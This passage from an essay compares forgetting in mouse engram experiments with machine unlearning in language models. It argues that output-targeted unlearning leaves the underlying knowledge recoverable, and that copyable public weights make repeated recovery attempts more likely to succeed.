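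The mouse experiments suggest that a memory may have to be active before new experience can make it inaccessible. Autore and colleagues prevented forgetting by silencing the engram cells for room A while the mice were in room B. O'Leary and colleagues sped up forgetting by repeatedly returning mice to the training box without its objects, but not when they used light to silence the original engram during the visits.

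Unlearning usually meets this condition, because the model processes the forget set while its weights change. It could therefore affect the old association more reliably than incidental interference does in people, which would make recovery less likely. Common methods lose much of this advantage because they target the model's answers. A small change in the late layers can remove an answer, and the training objective then puts little pressure on the model to change the underlying knowledge. Recovery becomes less likely only if the method changes the association itself.

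### Copies and repeated attempts

Testing an animal's memory can change that memory, as the misleading reminders did in Autore and colleagues' experiment. A researcher who damages a memory while trying to restore it cannot return the animal to its earlier state, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them before each attempt and start again from the copy.

Repeated attempts make even an unlikely recovery easier. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of restoring a fact and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

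1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Real attempts on the same model are not independent, and someone who does not know the answer may not recognise it among many wrong ones. Still, success on one copy is enough, and its owner can then duplicate the recovered model. A theory based on what one person can remember on one occasion will therefore underestimate the risk for models with public weights. The difference is smaller if a developer keeps the weights private and limits fine-tuning.

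Recovery is also easier to measure in networks than in brains, because networks can be copied. Researchers can compare an unlearned model with its own earlier weights, and they can train a control model that never learned the material. Animal studies have no exact equivalent of that control, because researchers can't raise the same mouse both with and without a memory.
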